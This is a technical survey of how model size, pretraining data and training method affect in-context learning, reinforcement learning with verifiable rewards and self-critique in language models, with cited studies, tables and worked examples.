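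The two 2023 studies disagree about GPT-3 175B. Pan and colleagues found that it learned arbitrary labels as well as true ones. The Google researchers found that it often lost more accuracy than any smaller GPT-3 model when they replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", and that reversed labels lowered its accuracy to chance but not below, so they classed it as a "small" model. The choice of tasks probably explains some of this difference, since GPT-3 175B was at chance on two of Google's datasets even with the true labels. Either way, the size at which task learning starts is not fixed, even for a single model.

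Instruction tuning, which hurt small LaMDA models in 2021, can change how much size matters for in-context learning. Flan-PaLM is the instruction-tuned version of PaLM. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, Flan-PaLM 8B beat PaLM 8B by 9.6 points and almost caught up with PaLM 62B, which is about eight times larger. With reversed labels, instruction tuning removed the advantage of size, and no Flan-PaLM model, even at 540B, followed the reversed labels often enough to score below chance.

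### Why larger models are easier to mislead

Following a prompt's examples when they contradict the model's prior knowledge helps if the user means what the examples show, but hurts if the labels are wrong. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical account in which both effects have the same cause.

They analyse a one-layer network that must predict a number from a list of features, where the correct answer is a weighted sum of those features and the weights differ from prompt to prompt. The network's size is r, the number of independent directions in the features that it can use. They prove that the best network of size r uses the r directions that vary most and ignores the others. If it had long prompts in training and now sees M examples, its expected squared error is roughly

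error ≈ A + [r(A + S + σ²) + S] / M.

Here S is the strength of the part of the rule that lies in directions the network uses, A is the strength of the part it misses, and σ² is the variance of random errors in the labels. A larger r reduces A, because the network misses less of the rule. But it also increases the second term, because every extra direction adds noise and a prompt holds too few examples to average it out.

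Suppose there are 16 examples and a rule of total strength 1 that lies entirely in the first four directions. With perfect labels, a network of size 4 has an error of 0.31 and one of size 12 has an error of 0.81. With label noise of variance 1, the errors rise to 0.56 and 1.56. Always answering zero would give an error of 1, which is better than the larger network does with noisy labels. The larger network has the lower error when the extra directions matter enough. If they held three quarters of the rule, its error with perfect labels would still be 0.81, while the smaller network's would be 1.02.

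Shi and colleagues proved a similar result for a two-layer network whose size is measured by its number of attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They also repeated the reversed-label test on Llama models from 3B to 70B, with 16 examples per prompt, and again the larger models' scores fell further. When they added an irrelevant sentence to each example, Llama 2 13B attended mostly to the relevant sentence, while Llama 2 70B attended to both.

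The theory explains random label errors better than complete label reversal. In the one-layer network, the prediction is proportional to the labels in the prompt, so reversing all of them reverses the answer at any network size. The network has no prior knowledge of what the labels mean, and that knowledge seems to stop small language models from following reversed labels. The theory therefore explains why large models are more easily distracted by random errors, but not why small ones keep to the usual meaning of "negative" when every example contradicts it.

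### Induction heads in two-layer models

A basic form of in-context learning appears in models far smaller than any of these. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers, some with only one or two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, which shows how much it benefits from the additional text.

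In small models with at least two layers, most of this benefit seems to come from a pair of attention heads in different layers. Suppose a passage has mentioned "the Dursleys", which the model reads as several tokens, and the current token is "Durs". The first head has already recorded, for every token, which token came before it. The second, called the induction head, uses these records to find the earlier token that followed "Durs", which is "leys", and makes "leys" more likely to come next. This mechanism works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training.

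Induction heads form abruptly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the benefit from context rises from under 0.15 nats (the unit of prediction error) to about 0.4, so the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the context as early in it. The benefit then stays near that level for the rest of training and is similar across many model sizes. One-layer models, however, gain little from context. They never form induction heads, because a single layer cannot chain two heads together.

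To test whether this was a coincidence, the team changed the architecture so that a head could look at a token and the one before it together. One-layer models then acquired the ability too, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studies the same question in a small network that learns labels from context. It also found that the sudden improvement coincides with the formation of induction heads, and that the first-layer heads contribute almost nothing directly to the trained network's answers.

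Olsson and colleagues have only correlational evidence for large models, and they present it as a hypothesis that induction heads explain most in-context learning in those models. The constant 0.4-nat improvement also contradicts the GPT-3 results less than it seems to. Large models already predict the 50th token better, so an equal improvement from there is probably harder to achieve. The measure also averages over ordinary text, where much of the benefit comes from repeated names and phrases. A two-layer model can complete a repeated name like "Dursleys" without being able to learn a new classification rule from 16 examples.

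### Training data as a substitute for size

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, got a small network to learn new labels from context by changing its training data. They used 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight labeled characters, followed by a ninth for the network to label. Their transformer had 12 layers, like the smallest GPT-3 model, but was 64 units wide instead of 768. It had about 600,000 parameters by the standard estimate (12 × layers × width²), not counting the part that processes the images.

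Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could have memorised the labels and ignored the context. Memorising could not help in the test, which used two characters the network had never seen. Each appeared four times, one labelled 0 and the other 1, assigned at random. The network then had to label another copy of one of them, which it would get right 50% of the time by guessing.

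The network learned to use the context only if the data had two properties. The characters had to come in bursts, with the one to be labelled having already appeared three times in the same sequence, and there had to be many different characters, each rare. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, improved in-context learning each time. Written language has both properties. Most words are rare, but a rare word that has appeared once in a text is likely to appear again soon.

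Networks that learned from context failed to memorise labels when all characters were equally common. They learned from context and memorised labels only when the frequencies were uneven, with the xth most common character appearing in proportion to 1/x<sup>α</sup>. The best value of α was 1, roughly the value for words in natural languages.

The architecture mattered too. Chan and colleagues trained two kinds of recurrent network on the same data as the transformers, with the same number of layers and parameters. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a summary. Neither kind beat chance at in-context learning across a wide search of training settings.

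Later work also finds that size is one factor among several. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, report that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining, and that models with more of this competition are worse at in-context learning. Their combination of two small models outperformed a single model with more than twice the parameters. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies small transformers trained on artificial sequences. Whether these networks could recognise new tasks depended on both their capacity and the number of different tasks in the training data. Networks trained on too few tasks did well in training but generalised poorly.

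*Beyond Model Size* (2026) makes the most extreme comparison, between a large vision model and one 7,000 times smaller. Both models have to infer a task from example pictures. The small model's error in estimating depth was 0.553 and the large model's was 0.538, with one way of coloring the examples. The small model scored better at coloring black-and-white pictures, even though only the large model had trained on that task. But neither model really performed the task, so the result is better evidence of the large model's failure than of the small model's ability.

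### An ability that nobody designed

Chain-of-thought prompting began as a deliberate technique, whereas people noticed in-context learning only after language models had acquired it. Before large language models, researchers who wanted a network to learn from a few examples trained it specifically to do so, for instance by reassigning the labels in every sequence. Chan and colleagues point out that neither the transformer architecture nor next-token prediction was designed to produce this ability.

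It is hard to say what counts as "the idea" in in-context learning. If it means putting examples in the prompt, Brown and colleagues measured its effect directly at eight model sizes. But on that definition, much of the credit goes to a discovery about what models could already do, and scale helped lead to that discovery. Brown and colleagues' own idea was to make the model larger, and they built one with ten times the parameters of any earlier model of its type to test whether in-context learning would improve with size.

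If "the idea" means whatever enables a model to learn in context, then it includes the transformer and the kind of text in the training data. Chan and colleagues found strong evidence against a pure scale explanation by switching the ability on and off while holding the number of parameters fixed. In the data, they changed how often items recurred and how many kinds there were, so the effect should not be credited to scale, even though scale includes training data. OpenAI did not have to choose those properties, because ordinary text already has them.

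## Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Developers deliberately train models to reason, whereas nobody designed in-context learning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from a program that checks the model's answers, for instance against the known result of a mathematics problem. In its pure form, the method uses no worked solutions and the model learns only from its own attempts, so a weak model has few successes to learn from.

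### How group-based training works

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It describes the method in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, a 2025 paper in *Nature*. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem. It chooses tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
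2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives the attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts become less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on a number called the advantage. For attempt i with reward r<sub>i</sub>, it is

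A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. A success has a stronger effect when it is rare. If only one of the 16 attempts is correct, its advantage is +3.87 and each wrong one has −0.26.

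Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, even those in mistaken steps that happen to lead to the right answer. To keep training stable, GRPO limits how much one round can change a token's probability and penalises the model for drifting far from a reference version of itself. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, estimates the expected reward with a second network about as large as the model. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation.

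### Groups that teach nothing

If every attempt in a group is wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the group gives the model no direction in which to improve. The same happens if every attempt is correct. Only a mixed group is useful. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability of one. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt and makes G attempts, it is

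1 − p<sup>G</sup> − (1 − p)<sup>G</sup>.

With 16 attempts, the formula gives these values:

| Chance of solving the problem in one attempt | Chance of a useful group |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 20% | 97% |
| 95% | 56% |
| 99% | 15% |

With groups of 16 attempts per problem, a model that solves problems 20% of the time learns from about 60 times as many groups as one that solves them 0.1% of the time. Larger groups help but take more compute. A model with a 0.1% success rate needs 160 attempts per problem for a 15% chance of a group it can learn from, while a model with a 1% success rate needs 16. According to *Reasoning Arena* (2026), all-wrong groups are common early in training, and all-correct groups become more common as the model improves.

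This can produce a size threshold even though the formula doesn't contain the model's size. If small models almost never solve the training problems and large ones sometimes do, only the large ones will improve. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran into this when they chose their training problems. They had each model try every problem 16 times and kept only the problems it solved at least once but not every time. On a set of graph tasks, their 1.5B- and 3B-parameter models solved no problem in 16 attempts, so they used only 7B and 8B models for those tasks.

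A model can cross this kind of threshold without getting larger. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three models of 1B to 1.7B parameters two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. The models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, but solved none of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. The two Qwen models still scored zero after reinforcement learning. When Qu first trained Qwen3-1.7B on 100 examples of combined operations, the model solved 6.4% of the problems before reinforcement learning and 45.2% afterwards.

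The third model, Gemma 3 1B, improved from zero to an average of 47.6% without any such examples. Qu found that before reinforcement learning, the model solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. A few successes can evidently be enough, since each one raises the chance of more. This also makes a threshold hard to find by testing a model beforehand, because a model that scores zero on 150 test problems may still solve a few of the thousands of training problems.

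### Small and large models at DeepSeek

The best-known evidence for a size threshold in this kind of training comes from DeepSeek's early experiments. DeepSeek first trained a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME competition problems. As their answers grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves and could not use the extra length to reason more accurately. DeepSeek then trained a 32B model and mixture-of-experts models with 230B and 671B parameters, and all three improved substantially. DeepSeek concluded that this training depends heavily on the base model's capacity and advised other researchers to test it on sufficiently large models.

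The same supplement contains a success at 7B. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, with about 10,000 updates. It then solved 22.3% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruct version of the same model and 9.3% for OpenAI's much better-known GPT-4o. On the 2025 AIME it scored 18.1%, and the instruct version scored 4.6%. (The instruct version is not the starting point of the training, so the differences are only a rough measure of the gain.)

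DeepSeek chose this model because Alibaba released it in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. The model's pretraining data therefore could not have included o1's reasoning. But it had been trained on a lot of mathematics, and the other 7B model may not have been. Size alone can't explain why one 7B model failed and the other succeeded.

Pretraining data may also have contributed to the 671B model's success. DeepSeek reports that the base model was trained on a substantial amount of mathematics and code, and credits this data for the model's ability to produce plausible candidate solutions. Some web pages in the training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek did not add them deliberately. The move from 16B to 671B shows that large models can benefit from reinforcement learning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of their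 size.

### Ten base models with the same training

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to ten base models with 0.5B to 32B parameters. They trained each model with the same settings on about 8,000 school and competition problems, matching the difficulty to the model's ability. The table gives percentage scores before and after training. The average covers six mathematics tests, and the AIME score is averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

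| Base model | Average of six tests | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1 → 20.9 | 0.3 → 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5 → 36.1 | 0.1 → 4.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 → 18.6 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 → 29.2 | 0.0 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 → 55.2 | 0.3 → 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 → 59.5 | 8.6 → 24.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 → 22.0 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 43.2 → 56.8 | 3.4 → 14.2 |
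| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 → 49.6 | 0.5 → 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 → 61.9 | 4.5 → 27.2 |

Every model's average score rose, including the 0.5B model's, so there is no size threshold in this range for ordinary mathematics problems. Some of the weaker models' gain probably comes from better answering habits, such as stopping when they have finished, which base models often fail to do before reinforcement learning.

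On the AIME, models appear to need a minimum size to benefit from reinforcement learning, but that size differs between families. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 4.1 points, while Llama-3.1-8B, with five times the parameters, gained nothing. Within the Mistral family, the 7B model's score barely changed and the 24B model gained 12.6 points. Zeng and colleagues note that the Qwen2.5 models were pretrained on a lot of synthetic data and could already follow instructions and check their own work before reinforcement learning.

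Qwen2.5-7B also illustrates why the relevant success rate is the one on the training problems. It initially solved only 0.3% of AIME problems, and at that rate on every training problem, only about 2% of its groups of 8 attempts would have been mixed. But it trained on easier problems, many of which it could already solve, and its AIME score rose to 15.6%.

Training on problems that are too hard can make a model worse. When Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on only the harder problems, its answers became much longer without becoming more accurate, and the training broke down. Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size, did best when trained on those problems and worst when trained on the easy ones. When the researchers subtracted a point for answers in the wrong format, Llama-3.1-8B optimized for the format and did not learn to solve the problems. Both failures would have looked like evidence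 that 7B or 8B parameters are too few if the researchers had not also tried easier problems and a simpler reward.

### Partial credit and training without known answers

Partial credit can make a group of attempts useful even when none is fully correct. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. One reward gave a point only for an answer that matched the reference exactly. Another gave partial credit for words shared with the reference, and a third added a small reward for properly formatted answers that shared none.

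The best run raised the average share of exactly correct answers on seven tests from 9.2% to 35.2%. The all-or-nothing reward produced the worst result in each of three repetitions, even though the researchers measured exact matches. This may be because partial credit more often gives different rewards to the attempts in a group. Earlier researchers had found reinforcement learning too unstable to teach search to models of 0.5B to 1B parameters unless a larger model helped.

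This result has some limits. Alibaba had already trained the 0.8B model further after pretraining, possibly with the help of larger models. Jayadas and colleagues also chose the best version of each trained model using the same tests they used to report its score, so the scores are somewhat too high. Partial credit doesn't always help. In a study of larger models that they cite, it did worse than exact matching because the models stopped giving final answers.

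The threshold can rise when the correct answers aren't known. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary GRPO with two methods that need no answer key. One treats the most common answer in a group of sampled answers as correct, and the other rewards the model's confidence in its own output. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems that Qwen2.5 models solved.

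| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.4 | 3.8 | 54.2 | 58.2 |
| Trained with known answers | 33.8 | 57.4 | 64.4 | 73.8 |
| Trained on the most common answer | 0.0 | 53.6 | 63.8 | 73.6 |
| Trained on the model's confidence | 20.8 | 47.0 | 59.6 | 72.2 |

At 7B parameters, the methods that didn't use known answers did almost as well as training with them. At 0.5B, training with known answers added 10.4 points, while the confidence reward lowered the score slightly and the majority vote reduced it to zero. The 0.5B model was therefore large enough to benefit from reinforcement learning, but too weak to provide its own training signal.

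Roy and colleagues found that early in training, the 0.5B model's groups often contained no correct answer. Such a group would have no effect if answers were scored against a known answer, but a majority vote gives the most common wrong answer a reward of 1, and the model learns to repeat it. This explains why a weak model gets worse rather than staying the same.

The researchers then changed the majority-vote method so that training began with the easiest problems and ignored groups in which no two answers agreed. They also added easy practice problems written by another language model. These changes moved the threshold below 0.5B: the 0.5B model reached 32.8%, close to its score when trained with known answers.

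The pattern in the other columns is less clear than it looks. The 1.5B model's starting score of 3.8% is far below the 29.6% that Zeng and colleagues measured for the same model, so most of its apparent gain probably comes from learning to present its answers properly. Larger size did not always prevent a bad reward from lowering a model's score. On GSM8K, the confidence reward lowered the 3B model's score from 73.3% to 26.6%, and even the 7B model lost about three points.

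### Right answers from wrong steps

Even a perfect answer key can lead a weak model astray, because it checks only the final answer. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse this mathematically. Their central quantity, the task-advantage ratio, compares how often attempts succeed when the model makes a particular choice at a particular step with how often they succeed when it does not:

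ratio = P(success | the model makes the choice) / P(success | the model does not make it).

Training makes the choice more likely if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1, whether or not the choice is correct.

In their simplest example, a model chooses between A and B twice. Two As are always correct, two Bs are correct on half of the problems, and a mixture is always wrong. Let p be the probability that the model chooses A at each step. An attempt that begins with A succeeds with probability p, because the second choice must also be A. An attempt that begins with B succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. Training therefore favours A only if p is greater than (1 − p)/2, or above one third.

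A model that starts at p = 0.5 succeeds 50% of the time after choosing A and 25% of the time after choosing B, so it moves towards A and eventually gets every problem right. A model that starts at p = 0.2 succeeds 20% of the time after A and 40% after B, so it learns to choose B every time, and its accuracy stays at one half. Both models can represent the right solution, but the weaker one is too unlikely to follow a correct first step with a correct second one.

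This trap differs from the problem of groups that are all wrong. In the theory, the model keeps trying until it succeeds and trains only on its successes, so it never lacks a reward, and more attempts would not free it from the trap. If the right choice has a steady advantage at every step, however, the number of updates needed grows only with the square of the number of steps. Barzilai and colleagues expect most real reasoning problems to be of this kind, since a wrong step usually makes a correct answer less likely.

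Real models can also reach correct answers through reasoning that doesn't support them. Rahman and colleagues trained several models on just eight mathematics problems. By the time each model's reward on those problems stopped rising, Qwen2.5-1.5B had gained 32.1 points on MATH-500, while Llama-3.2-3B, with twice the parameters, had gained 10.8. Llama's reward stopped rising sooner, after 55 updates instead of 170. It was apparently memorising answers. According to another language model that the researchers used as a judge, the steps in Llama's correct solutions supported the answer much less often than those in Qwen's.

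Llama's attempts were also more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of exploration does not explain its poor results. In a separate test, the researchers replaced some of the known answers with wrong ones. Qwen models still improved at mathematics when up to 70% of the answers were wrong, but Llama's results got worse at 50%. A model that improves despite so many wrong answers must already have most of what it needs, so it is harder to credit the reward with teaching it to reason.

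### Habits that a model needs beforehand

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tried to identify what the Llama models lacked. They compared Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same PPO training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

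The researchers looked for four habits in the models' output: checking a result, backtracking from an approach that fails, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen already showed all four more often than the 3B Llama, and as it improved, it also checked and backtracked more. The larger Llama-3.1-70B generally showed these habits more often than the 3B version, but it still seldom backtracked. Size seems to help a model acquire the habits but doesn't guarantee them.

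To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that contained them, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Primed this way, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen after the same reinforcement learning. Solutions with wrong answers worked just as well if they contained the habits. Priming with an empty chain of thought, or one filled with placeholder text, left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so longer output did not cause the improvement.

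Because priming on Countdown might help only with Countdown, the researchers also continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages chosen for displaying the same habits. Llama again improved as much as Qwen. In both experiments, Llama crossed the threshold with 3B parameters, though the priming examples came from a much stronger model.

Habits such as checking and backtracking don't need to be common before training. Zeng and colleagues found that they rose from almost none of Mistral-Small-24B's answers to about half during training. A model probably needs a few successful attempts that contain the habit, and training can then make it more frequent.

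Rahman and colleagues repaired Llama-3.2-3B in a similar way and tested the effects of extra pretraining and full reasoning separately. They continued its pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with either full reasoning or only the final solution. After fine-tuning on full reasoning, the model improved during reinforcement learning with just eight training problems, an answer key that was 70% wrong, or a majority vote instead of an answer key. After fine-tuning on only final solutions, it failed to improve with eight problems or the majority vote, despite the extra pretraining. Full reasoning without the extra pretraining brought smaller gains and was not enough to overcome the faulty answer key.

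### Pretraining and reinforcement learning in chess

The models in these comparisons differ in data, size and training method. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training their own models on chess, from random parameters to the end of reinforcement learning.

They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5M to 1B parameters, to predict moves in games people had played online. Each move consists of four tokens, which give the piece, where it starts, where it lands and any special feature such as check. They then fine-tuned the models to reason before moving. A model's "chain of thought" is a list of possible continuations of the game, written only as moves.

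The study used GRPO for reinforcement learning on chess puzzles with a single correct line of play. A model got a reward of 1 if it found every move in the line and 0 otherwise. The study compared 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, using models of 20M, 50M, 200M and 680M parameters pretrained for different lengths of time.

Reinforcement learning raised the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt in all these runs, so the tests showed no minimum model size for it to work. For a given amount of computation spent on reinforcement learning, models with a lower pretraining loss, the average error in their predictions of human moves, reached higher scores. The rank correlation between loss and score had an absolute value of 0.93 at the smallest amount of computation and 0.99 at the largest, where 1 would mean that ranking the models by loss exactly predicted their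 ranking by score.

Shen and colleagues summarise the results in a formula for the score after reinforcement learning:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log<sub>10</sub> C − log<sub>10</sub> C<sub>ref</sub>).

Here L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, and C the computation spent on reinforcement learning. C<sub>ref</sub> is a fixed reference amount, so f(L) is the score at that amount. The second term describes how fast the model learns. For example, if g is 5 points, ten times as much reinforcement learning adds 5 points and a hundred times as much adds 10.

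The learning speed g rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84), so each tenfold increase in pretraining data added about the same amount to the speed at which the model learned from rewards. Parameter count had a weaker effect on speed after controlling for the amount of data. Size still affects a model's final score because larger models reach a lower loss, but longer pretraining can also lower a small model's loss.

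With a fixed budget, starting reinforcement learning early on a poorly pretrained model worked less well than pretraining it for longer first. For the 20M model, the best share of the budget to spend on reinforcement learning was only 5% when the budget was small, and rose to 32% as the budget grew. The benefit of reinforcement learning thus increased gradually with the quality of the starting model. A researcher who tested only one weak and one strong model could mistake this gradual rise for a threshold.

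The formula describes puzzles of intermediate difficulty but fails when a model can already solve nearly all of the test. The models rarely solved the hardest puzzles, which the team left out of the overall scores. Every model had been trained to write out continuations before reinforcement learning began, so the study does not cover models that do not already reason.

To check the result outside chess, the team trained a 1B language model mostly on mathematical text and saved 14 versions of it at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They then gave each version the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Again, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher final score, and the learning speed rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the token count. Since all 14 versions had 1B parameters, the differences came entirely from pretraining. The experiment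 did not test the effect of changing a language model's size.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or brings out ones that the base model already has. The important question for the threshold is how often the base model produces a successful attempt. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model, raising its AIME score from 10.0% to 19.3%. The base model scored 18.4% when they replaced about 4% of its tokens with the trained model's choices, so it could evidently produce most of the solution itself. In chess, Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes strengthened correct moves that the model had given a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong ones.

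### Learning from a larger model instead

A small model that cannot find good solutions can learn from those of a larger model, a method called distillation. The DeepSeek team compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. They trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science, and another on 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning. The table also includes two smaller distilled models.

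| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 40.2 |
| 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 57.2 |
| 7B, distilled from R1 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 37.6 |
| 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 16.9 |

The distilled 32B model scored 25.6 points higher on the AIME than the 32B model trained with reinforcement learning. Even the distilled 7B model beat the reinforcement-learning model on that test, though it did slightly worse at programming. The 32B model was large enough for reinforcement learning to work, but it still learned much more from R1's solutions than from its own.

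The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, R1. DeepSeek produced R1 by training its 671B model, which is more than 20 times the size of the 32B model, partly with the same kind of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME. DeepSeek recommends distillation for improving small models because it is more effective and takes less compute, but says that surpassing the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

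## Self-critique and self-correction

In self-critique, a model answers a question, writes a critique of its answer, and revises the answer if it finds a fault. The model has to judge whether its own answer is correct, whereas in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each attempt against an answer key.

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*. Heather buys two packs of four razors at $4 a pack, with a buy-one-get-one-free offer and a $2 coupon. PaLM-2-L, a large version of Google's PaLM 2, left out the offer and calculated that she paid $6, or 75 cents a razor. When the researchers had the model check this answer, it correctly identified the second pack as free and calculated a price of 25 cents a razor.

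### When a second look helps

Checking can also do harm, because the model may reject a correct answer and replace it with a wrong one. Let a be the share of first answers that are right. Suppose that the critique flags a wrong answer with probability d and a right one with probability e. The model then repairs a flagged wrong answer with probability r and spoils a flagged right one with probability s. The change in accuracy is

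(1 − a) × d × r − a × e × s.

Suppose a weak model gets half its answers right. When it checks them, it flags 60% of its wrong answers but corrects only 10% of those, which gains 3 points. It also flags 50% of its right answers and makes 40% of those wrong, which loses 10 points, so checking lowers its accuracy by 7 points. Suppose a stronger model also starts at 50%, but flags 80% of its wrong answers and corrects half of those, which gains 20 points. It flags only 10% of its right answers and makes 40% of those wrong, which loses 2 points, so its accuracy rises by 18 points.

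The next table combines the two illustrations and shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The chance of making a flagged right answer wrong stays at 40%.

| | Weak critic (flags 60% of wrong answers, 50% of right ones) | Strong critic (flags 80% and 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs 10% of flagged wrong answers | −7 | +2 |
| Repairs 50% of flagged wrong answers | +5 | +18 |

A better critic alone raises the weak model's score by 9 points, and better repair alone raises it by 12. Together they raise it by 25, which is 4 points more than the sum of the separate gains, because the better critic flags more errors and the model can now fix them.

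The gain from checking also depends on the starting accuracy. With the strong model's rates, checking stops helping once about 91% of the first answers are right, and at 95% it lowers accuracy by almost 2 points. A model can therefore get better at critiquing answers and still gain less from checking, because fewer of its first answers are wrong.

### Early results on size

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned five OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a text, criticise the summary and revise it. In one example, a model described the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom, wrote in its critique that the story takes place in a video game, and named Minecraft in its revised summary.

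Human judges found larger models' critiques of their own summaries helpful more often, even though those summaries were harder to fault. The judges found nothing to criticise in under 15% of the weakest models' summaries and in over 30% of the best models'. Revision clearly improved the larger models' summaries but did little or nothing for the smaller models' summaries. When the researchers always used a model's revision, whether or not the model rated it above the original, the small models did exceptionally badly.

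The study gives no threshold in parameters. The five models had different pretraining data, so the researchers ranked them by their prediction error after fine-tuning. It is also unclear how much the critiques contributed. Writing eight new summaries and keeping the one the model rated best worked about as well as revising with critiques, for roughly the same computation. Writing eight revisions without critiques, and again keeping the best, may have worked better.

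Luo and colleagues tested the critic separately. They collected answers from PaLM 2 models of five sizes and sampled one right and one wrong answer to each question, so a critic guessing at random would score about 50%. They favored wrong answers that a model gave often, since these are the most convincing.

Larger PaLM 2 models were better at judging their own answers to school mathematics problems. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions, models of every size judged their own answers at about chance level. The researchers suggest that a wrong answer in mathematics often comes from a slip that the model can catch when it checks, whereas a wrong answer on TruthfulQA comes from a false belief that it still holds. PaLM-2-L did beat chance on a pool of TruthfulQA answers from several models, so it could apparently recognise some misconceptions that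 it didn't share.

None of the models did well at judging code without running it. Even PaLM-2-L was right only 54% of the time.

Despite these weaknesses, some large models could use their own judgements to improve slightly. Each model answered every school mathematics problem 64 times and gave its most common answer. When the models first discarded answers they judged wrong, but only on the problems they were least sure of, accuracy rose from 91.3% to 92.7% for PaLM 2 and from 95.8% to 96.2% for GPT-4. This method is less risky than revision because a mistaken critique removes only one of the 64 votes, whereas a mistaken revision can replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

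### Moral self-correction at 22B parameters and below

The best-known size threshold for self-correction comes from Anthropic's *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023). Ganguli, Askell and colleagues tested models of eight sizes, from 810M to 175B parameters, all trained on human feedback. They reported that the ability to avoid biased output on request appears at 22B.

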